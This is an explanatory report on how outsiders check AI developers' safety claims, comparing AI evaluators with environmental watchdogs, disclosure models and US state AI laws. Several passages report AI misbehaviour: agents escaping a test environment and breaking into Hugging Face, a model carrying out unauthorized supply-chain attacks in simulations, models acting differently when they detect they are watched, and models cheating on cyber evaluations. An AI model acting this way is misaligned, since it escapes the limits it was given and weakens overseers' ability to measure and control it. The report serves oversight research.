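# Outside scrutiny of AI safety claims: the capacity and independence of evaluators, journalists and watchdogs

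## What it takes to check an AI safety claim from outside

A safety claim is a developer's public statement about a model's risks, its safeguards or the company's safety practices. The claims with the most at stake come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the scores and writes the card, so readers need someone outside the company to check whether the claims are true.

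How hard it is to check an AI safety claim from outside depends on the claim. Claims about safeguards are the easiest to test, because safeguards act on the product the public uses. In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, showed that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped them from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Claims about a model's capabilities are harder to check. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester cannot tell whether it could have provided the information, and may need a version without the safeguards to find out. Checking claims about company practice, such as that staff test every model before anyone uses it internally, takes documents and interviews, because these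 practices leave almost no trace in the product.

An outside evaluator, in the broad sense, is any person or body that tests a developer's models or examines its practices and that the developer does not own or govern. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialize in testing models, sometimes before release and by agreement with the developer. Government institutes run similar tests, with an emphasis on national security. Academics study models through whatever access they can get, and journalists rely on documents and on people who talk to them. Campaign groups read what companies publish, file records requests and press for rules.

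### Capacity and independence

The value of an outsider's check depends on the outsider's capacity and independence, and it is easy to have one without the other. Capacity means the people, skills, time, computing power and access needed to check a claim. Independence means freedom to choose what to test, how to test it and what to publish, without undue influence from the developer or a funder.

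The US government's own evaluator has had far better access than most outsiders. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allowed testing in classified settings. But in June Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had directed the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at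 the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The story also described the center as "tiny", so its strength was its access more than its staff. By then it was working under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center's tests may still do some good, since developers can fix the problems it finds, but evaluations that stay inside the government don't help the public judge whether a system card is accurate.

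The Protect Democracy Project, a US nonprofit, can by contrast publish freely but can't get the information it wants. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

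That dispute concerns government papers, but a critic who has only a developer's published material faces much the same problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose third-party audits of the leading AI companies and argue that public information is rarely detailed enough to support real assurance. A reader usually cannot reconstruct the exact conditions of a test, judge whether its result would hold in other conditions, or tell whether the company softened or left out negative findings. More access does not by itself solve the problem, because developers typically grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

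### Selective disclosure and the threat of an audit

A system card can mislead through selective disclosure, which means publishing favorable facts while withholding unfavorable ones. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the seven with reassuring results, the card gives a misleading impression even though every number in it is correct.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents a formal economic model of selective disclosure in environmental reporting, the practice popularly called greenwash. One of its examples is a voluntary US program for reporting greenhouse gases, which let electric utilities report on single projects instead of the whole company. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities legally reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the program cut theirs. Lyon and Maxwell think the model applies equally to any area where an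 incomplete account might look hypocritical.

The model has one company with two activities. Each activity either succeeds, with probability *r*, and is worth *u* to the company, or fails and is worth the smaller amount *d*. The manager learns each activity's outcome with probability *θ* before having to report. Outsiders can verify anything the manager discloses, so the manager can mislead them only by withholding information. The manager wants investors to value the company as highly as possible.

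A manager who knows of one success and one failure can report both, which gives the company a value of *u* + *d*, or report only the success, which leaves investors guessing about the other activity. Investors in the model mark the company down because the manager may be hiding a failure. But they cannot tell whether the manager is hiding something or does not know, so the company still gains from the silence. The gain is less than *r*(*u* − *d*), which is what the company would gain if investors took silence for ignorance and valued the activity at its average, *ru* + (1 − *r*)*d*. With no penalty, the manager always hides the failure.

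Lyon and Maxwell then add an activist who investigates any company that reports a success without accounting for both activities. The probability that the activist carries out an audit, finds the hidden failure and punishes the company is *α*. The penalty, perhaps a boycott or bad publicity, is *P*, so the expected penalty is *αP*. The most a company could gain by concealing a failure is *u* − *d*. Once *αP* passes half of that, no company hides failures every time, although some still do so part of the time. Once *αP* reaches *u* − *d*, no company greenwashes.

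The activist in this model punishes concealment but not poor performance, so the timing of the audit matters. Later events may reveal that an activity failed, but not whether the manager knew this when writing the report. To find that out, someone has to examine what the company knew at the time. Similarly, an accident after an AI system's release is evidence that the system was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the developer already had a bad test result when it published the system card.

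Pressure to stop disclosing selectively can also lead some companies to disclose nothing. Lyon and Maxwell show that when penalties are high, companies with a success rate above *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*) go silent and those below it disclose fully, where *θ* is the chance that the manager knows each outcome. This threshold is about 0.67 when *θ* = 0.5 and about 0.91 when *θ* = 0.9. A company with a good reputation gains little from announcing one more success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it prefers to stay silent as long as outsiders might think it doesn't know the outcome. That is harder to believe when everyone knows that the company measures its own performance carefully. If this carries over to AI, the developers most likely to respond to scrutiny by publishing less are the well-regarded ones whose internal testing is patchy or obscure.

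### What happened among large companies

The best-known test of whether scrutiny has this effect again comes from environmental reports. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They found that companies doing more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms of transparency.

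An earlier working paper with the same title, by Marquis and Toffel, explains the measure in detail. It uses data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies cause. Trucost lists the pollutants and resources relevant to a company's industries, then calculates what share of them the company reports on and what share of its total estimated damage those reported items account for. The measure of selective disclosure is the first share minus the second. In the working paper's example, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of 27 relevant indicators, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of its estimated damage. The difference of 30 percentage points means that the railroad looks more open than it is, because the five indicators it left out account for almost half of the damage.

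In the working paper's results, a company one standard deviation worse in environmental performance scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. The dirtiest companies thus tended to report less selectively, even though they had the most to hide. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016), a summary for general readers, attributes this to closer scrutiny of heavy polluters by regulators and civil society, which makes selective reporting harder to get away with.

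Marquis and Toffel found no overall relationship between the number of environmental groups per million people in a country and selective disclosure by its companies. But where such groups were more numerous, the heavier polluters in particular disclosed less selectively. Civil liberties and political rights showed the same pattern, with no direct effect but a clear one among the companies that did more damage. Watchdogs therefore seem to matter where they have a reason to scrutinize a company.

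There are reasons for caution. The data are observational, and the researchers could not see motives, so some of the selective reporting may have been inattention. A low score is also a weaker sign of openness than it appears. A steel maker that publishes its greenhouse gas emissions and nothing else scores well, since those emissions dominate its damage. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, exactly like one that publishes everything, which means that the measure does not pick up the silence Lyon and Maxwell warn about. (Dropping the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results.)

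The larger difficulty in applying the study to AI is that outsiders have no obvious way to estimate the result of an unpublished test of a model. Trucost could estimate a railroad's undisclosed pollution from revenues and industry-wide data, without the railroad's help, and environmental groups can often take their own measurements. An outsider who wants to know what a missing AI test result would have been generally has to run the test, which requires the right kind of access to the model.

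### When withholding a bad result pays

The reasoning so far reduces to one condition. Let *g* be what a company gains by withholding a bad result, *p* the chance that the result comes out anyway, and *L* the loss the company suffers if it does. Withholding pays when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

This is a simpler form of Lyon and Maxwell's comparison, except that their *α* includes the chance that punishment succeeds, while *p* covers only the chance of exposure. *L* therefore has to be an average that includes cases where a finding comes out and nobody reacts.

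Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 10 units of money by withholding a bad result and loses 50 if it is exposed. The developer breaks even when the chance of exposure, *p*, is 10/50 = 0.2. Below that, it does better by withholding the result.

A problem is exposed only if someone checks for it, is able to see it, and is free to publish it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance that someone checks is 0.5, the chance that they see the problem if they check is 0.5, and the chance that they are free to publish if they have checked and seen it is 0.6. Then the chance of exposure is *p* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, the expected loss is 7.5, and withholding is the better option.

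| Invented case | Someone checks | Can see the problem | Free to publish | *p* | Expected loss (*p* × 50) | Does withholding pay (*g* = 10)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 7.5 | Yes |
| More freedom to publish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 11.25 | No |
| Deeper access under a stricter contract | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 6.75 | Yes |
| Full access, no publication | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

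Raising only the freedom to publish, from 0.6 to 0.9, is enough to change the result. The conditional reading matters because a developer may offer closer access in exchange for tighter control over the report, as in the third row. An evaluator who accepts sees far more, but the chance of public exposure falls. The last row roughly describes a government center that tests unreleased models and publishes nothing.

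Because none of the three factors can exceed 1, *p* cannot be larger than the smallest of them. If the threshold is 0.2, a critic with only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the problem cannot deter the company, however diligent and outspoken the critic is. Similarly, extra money for evaluators does not increase deterrence if a confidentiality clause stops them from publishing what they find. A right to publish also adds little if they can see only the finished product.

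The condition assumes that the company already has a bad result to withhold, but a developer can avoid having one by not running the test. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has no incentive to invest in better internal measurement, because its silence looks worse the better informed it is known to be. They conclude that public policy may have to push companies to measure their own performance, since the threat of an audit works best on a company that cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

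## How environmental groups use their own data and the courts

Environmental law in the United States often makes polluters measure or estimate what they release and file the results, so they cannot claim not to know. Environmental groups compare these filings with legal limits and with their own measurements. In some cases, the groups can also sue the polluter themselves.

### Reports that polluters must file

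The best-known US register is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Toxics Release Inventory. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next year a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious chemical release. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, environmental groups around the country stepped up their demands for data on chemicals released beyond factory grounds. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

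Under that law, facilities in certain industries that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must report each year how much they release, treat, recycle or burn for energy. The list covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *TRI Overview*. Reports are due on July 1, the agency publishes the latest figures later that month, and the records go back to 1987. EPA says the register, which does not limit pollution, is meant to give companies a strong incentive to improve by making their figures public.

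Discharge monitoring reports are more useful in court. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which usually limits each pollutant. The operator samples its own wastewater, typically reports the results every month, and certifies them under threat of criminal penalties. The public can read these reports, and the operator cannot withhold its discharge figures as a trade secret, so anyone can compare the permit's limit with the amount the company admits to discharging.

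### Measurements that need nobody's permission

Some groups also measure pollution directly. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) combined measurements at industry sites with aircraft readings and estimated that the industry emitted about 60% more methane than the EPA's inventory showed. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US nonprofit, coordinated much of that research, and in March 2024 it launched its own satellite, MethaneSAT, to measure emissions across whole oil and gas regions. A satellite can observe a gas field without the owner's consent, but it is expensive and can fail. The group lost contact with MethaneSAT in June 2025, after about 15 months.

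The tests that exposed Volkswagen cost far less. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organization, commissioned them from West Virginia University. European researchers had found that diesel cars on certain routes emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The ICCT was trying to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible by testing diesels sold under the stricter US limits, and was not looking for fraud, according to the test team's slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, 2016). The university proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387.

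*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests in detail. The team rented two of its three cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW, and got the third, a Volkswagen Passat, from a private owner. It did not need Volkswagen's permission, because the owners could lend their cars, the roads were public and the exhaust could be measured at the tailpipe. The legal limit was also public. The researchers put portable gas analyzers in the cars and drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, covering highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State.

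On the five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The team also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test cycle in a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. There the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometer and the Passat 0.016, both below the limit of about 0.044. While at the laboratory, the team checked its portable equipment against the regulator's instruments, which made it hard to blame the equipment for the difference between the road and laboratory results.

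Thompson and colleagues did not name the carmakers in their May 2014 report and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three vehicles. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On September 3, 2015, its engineers admitted to the California regulator that the cars had a "defeat device", software that ran the pollution controls fully only when it recognized an official test. The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, and within a week the university linked its results to Volkswagen in a statement on WVU Today (2015). The EPA's own checks of cars in use had missed the problem.

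The outsiders' road tests, which cost under $70,000, revealed a discrepancy but could not establish its cause. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen confessed only after it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

### Taking a polluter to court

A citizen suit lets a private person or group enforce a public law. Under the Clean Water Act, the group must first notify the company, the state and the EPA of the alleged violations, then wait 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. If the government is already diligently pursuing the company in court, the group cannot file a separate suit. Otherwise it can sue in federal court, where a judge may order the company to comply and impose a penalty, which can now exceed $68,000 per day for each violation. The penalty goes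 to the US Treasury, but the judge can make the company pay the group's legal costs, so a small organization can afford to bring a strong case.

Under the Clean Water Act, a company's own reports can prove a violation, because liability does not depend on intent or carelessness. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court noted that a Virginia meatpacker's discharge monitoring reports recorded its repeated violations between 1981 and 1984. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* the same year, a federal appeals court refused to let a company escape liability by arguing that sampling errors had made its reports overstate its pollution. In *Gwaltney*, the Supreme Court also ruled that citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past.

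In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), the company had tried to avoid a citizen suit. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and discharged treated wastewater into the North Tyger River. Between 1987 and 1995 it exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. When Friends of the Earth and a local group gave notice in April 1992 that they would sue, Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue the company first. Laidlaw drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could sue. They sued anyway, and the trial judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the case proceed.

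The judge fined Laidlaw $405,800. He had found that the company gained $1,092,581 by not complying, so the fine and the settlement together came to less than half of that. In the earlier condition, *g* was larger than *L* even though exposure was certain, unless *L* included legal costs. The judge counted these costs and thought they would make the total large enough to deter further violations.

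He also found no proof that the discharges had harmed the environment. This raised the question of standing, the legal right to bring a case, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that the relevant injury was to the plaintiffs rather than to the river. It was enough that members of the groups had given up swimming, fishing or picnicking there because they reasonably feared the pollution. The Court also reasoned that a penalty paid to the government could help them by discouraging further violations.

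The Court had set stricter limits in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The group challenged a federal rule that no longer required US agencies to consult on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of its members had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of threatened animals, and hoped to return some day. The Court held that such vague plans did not establish an imminent injury. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not give standing to people whose only complaint was that the government had failed to follow the law.

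The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty with more than 40 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, is more generous, but the United States is not a party. The treaty entitles anyone to request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority should normally answer within a month. Commercial secrecy is a weaker ground for refusal when the information concerns emissions. Environmental groups that meet the conditions in national law can challenge permits for major projects without identifying a member who would be affected. The treaty also provides for challenges to private companies that break environmental law, although each country can restrict who may bring them.

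### Weaknesses on the environmental side

Much of the evidence comes from the polluters. The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets facilities submit reasonable estimates and does not require them to install monitors. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air releases with readings from EPA monitors. Large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Using auditors does not fully solve the problem. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported false readings.

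Official monitoring also has gaps, since many US air monitors have run only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that air in monitored areas was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness with software that recognized when a car was being tested.

Environmental groups have conflicts of interest too. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club accepted more than $25 million for its campaign against coal from donors in the natural gas industry, most of it from Aubrey McClendon, the head of Chesapeake Energy. Gas competes with coal, so the donors stood to gain from the campaign even if every statement in it was true. The club later ended the arrangement.

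Public data can also disappear when a government stops collecting it. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries its program covers. The same year it postponed the start of one-time reporting on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from July 2025 to April 2026. It also proposed to exempt many importers and manufacturers from that reporting.

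### What AI companies have to reveal

Outside testing of AI is most like environmental testing when the product has been released. Anyone can open an account and query a public model, much as the West Virginia team rented a Jetta, and the Government Accountability Office's investigators needed no special access to show that chatbot safeguards could fail. But a developer usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can see the tests, change the model between them or close the tester's account. Its terms of service may also forbid some tests.

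Testers of AI products usually have no equivalent of the nitrogen oxide limit. Frontier developers largely write the standards for their own models, in documents that describe which risks they test for and what safeguards each risk requires. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published documents to argue that the company had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against model misbehavior that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Environmental groups make a similar comparison when they check discharge reports against permits, but OpenAI had written the standard itself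 and could offer its own interpretation of it.

Outsiders have a harder time checking risks that arise inside an AI company. Environmental groups can measure a factory's pollution once it leaves the site, but training records, unreleased models and logs of failed experiments normally stay inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general investigated, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI responded that every major AI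 lab faces this problem and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, but neither law creates a public register of them. Under California's SB 53, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The law exempts the reports from public records requests, along with developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally (California Legislature). An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act has similar exemptions. The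 Toxics Release Inventory, by comparison, identifies the facility, the chemical and the amount.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring count only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. California uses the same criteria, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Many of the 80 incidents in the complaint might therefore not have qualified.

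### Who may enforce the AI laws

Private groups cannot sue under either law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue for penalties. New York's law also relies on its attorney general and expressly creates no private right to sue. Under both laws, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

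| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for missing or false registration filings and unpaid fees |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
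| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public sees of incident reports | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymized yearly totals from 2028 |
| Can a private group sue under it? | No | No |

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue if a developer violates their rights, but this protects employees and does not help outsiders enforce the rest of the law.

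Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the New York office, which may review the report but does not have to. A notice under the Clean Water Act has more force because the group that sent it can sue if the government does nothing for 60 days. The 1986 law behind the Toxics Release Inventory also lets citizens sue a facility that fails to file its annual report. Neither the California nor the New York law has a provision allowing groups to sue over a missing incident report.

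California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, may offer another route. The attorney general's case against OpenAI relies on this law and on public nuisance law. Private plaintiffs can also sue under the competition law if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter the practice. A group that had spent money responding to a misleading safety claim might therefore be able to seek a court order, though not civil penalties. It is unclear whether the group could base such a case on a breach of SB 53.

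These state rules may not last. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

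Congress could add a citizen suit to a federal AI law, but plaintiffs would still have to satisfy *Lujan*. A company could easily show an injury if an escaped agent had broken into its servers. A campaign group that objected to a missing test result in a system card would find it much harder, unless the law gave the public a right to that result. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue the federal election regulator over information they argued the law required a lobbying group to publish. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court indicated that people denied information they are legally entitled to must also show that the denial had consequences for them.

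## How many AI evaluators there are and what they cover

Developers run most of the tests that appear in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, identifies who carried out each evaluation in 75 public system cards. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers.

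This count can include only what companies and evaluators disclose. System cards often refer to outside testers without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind typically does not identify them. The count also leaves out tests that no system card cites, such as much academic work on released models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, draws on 248 outside sources as well as 186 release reports from developers, and finds the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The number of evaluations also does not measure effort, since a single evaluation may be a standard set of questions that a script can run in an afternoon or several weeks of work by experts.

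These omissions probably make outside scrutiny look more limited than it is, but mostly for models that have already been released. Before a release, outsiders usually depend on the developer for access, and the developer has little reason to omit a reassuring outside test from the card. The main exception is government testing, because the results may stay secret.

### The main evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. The last column below gives their approximate figures for individual organizations.

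| Evaluator | Type | Specialty | Size in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Private | What AI agents can do on their own, and the risk of losing control of them | 21–50 staff |
| Apollo Research | Private | Deception by models | 15–20 staff |
| SecureBio | Private | Biological risks | No estimate |
| Irregular | Private | Security, including models' hacking ability | No estimate |
| Transluce | Private | Tests that use models' internal workings | No estimate |
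| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, persuasion, safeguards, loss of control | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year |
| CAISI | Government (US) | National security risks | Substantially fewer resources than AISI |

In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months to expand its team and research, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is only about a seventh of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California and New York treat a frontier developer as large, and the money may have to last more than one year.

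METR's published work covers a narrow group of companies. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came out of partnerships with developers and cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen series), which METR tested without the companies' involvement. None of the 15 reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. METR also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026.

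According to AISI, the responsible government department had one AI researcher when the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Like CAISI, it can use national security information in its tests, but it publishes far more than most government evaluators. Some of its published findings are unwelcome to developers. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

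Even the larger evaluators are small compared with the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues say outside assessors generally have a fraction of a frontier developer's computing budget, staff and specialized tools, and put in a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams.

### What the tests leave out

Outside evaluators who receive non-public information from developers mostly test what a model can do, and sometimes its tendencies, such as whether it deceives people in certain situations. The tests usually cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, along with deception. Assessors usually cannot see the AI systems that a company uses internally. Specialists such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break a model's safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues found less work on whether a company would notice misuse spread over several accounts. They also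 knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

The way developers word their safety claims also limits what evaluators can check. Companies' safety frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk and describe the effectiveness of safeguards vaguely. An evaluator can measure how often a safeguard fails, but cannot confirm or refute a company's claim that it is effective if the company never states how often it should work.

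Coverage also varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, and Google DeepMind uses them but gives less detail. Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Evaluators can still examine Chinese models afterwards, especially when the developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, published in July 2026, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks.

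Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object to the focus on catastrophic risks and on models in isolation. They argue that the need for an independent check depends on how an organization uses a model. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may warrant an outside evaluation. But the company rarely has the developer's information about the model, so it cannot easily arrange a thorough test itself. If evaluators took on this work as well, a field of a few hundred people would have to cover many more systems.

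Brundage and colleagues think that existing organizations could not immediately give every frontier developer the deepest kind of audit, although broad coverage at a more basic level is probably achievable.

### Time, computing power and people

Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. By contrast, aviation regulators take months to certify an aircraft. Technical problems also use up some of the evaluators' time. A fault in the developer's interface may show up only after a test has run for hours, and an update to the model halfway through can invalidate the earlier results.

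The timing of a test matters as well as its length. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to work inside developers, but it is hard to see how testing a finished model could prevent an incident that happens before the model is finished.

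Short tests also tend to make models look safer than they are. The worst behavior an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, since a longer or more skillful test might have found something worse.

Computing costs have a similar effect. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, partly because long runs are expensive. AISI found that raising the cap changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of AI progress. In separate work with Irregular, it found that evaluators need large budgets to understand the hacking ability of recent models. An evaluator who cannot afford such runs may report that a model cannot do something that a well-funded attacker could get it to do. AISI has released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, which saves money on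 easier measurements.

People with the right skills are scarce. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that part of the work. Evaluators have to compete with developers to recruit many of these people. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but government agencies often cannot match private pay, so a larger budget may add fewer experts than expected.

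### Methods that lag behind the models

Evaluators do not yet know how to measure some of the risks, so more staff and money would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that researchers have not settled on a way to measure the risk that increasingly powerful AI systems will try to weaken human control or take over. Developers report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

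Models can also behave differently when an evaluator is watching. In August 2026, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, Krywko reports. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, which makes these changes in behavior harder to detect.

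Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that having people review random interactions would be enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both sampling and a way to find problems in advance, and sampling requires records of real use that developers hold.

In July 2026 AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may score high without having the skill the test was meant to measure, so evaluators also have to read records of what the model did. With long-running agents, this adds a lot of work to a test that may already have a deadline of a few days.

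### Contributing to a test without controlling it

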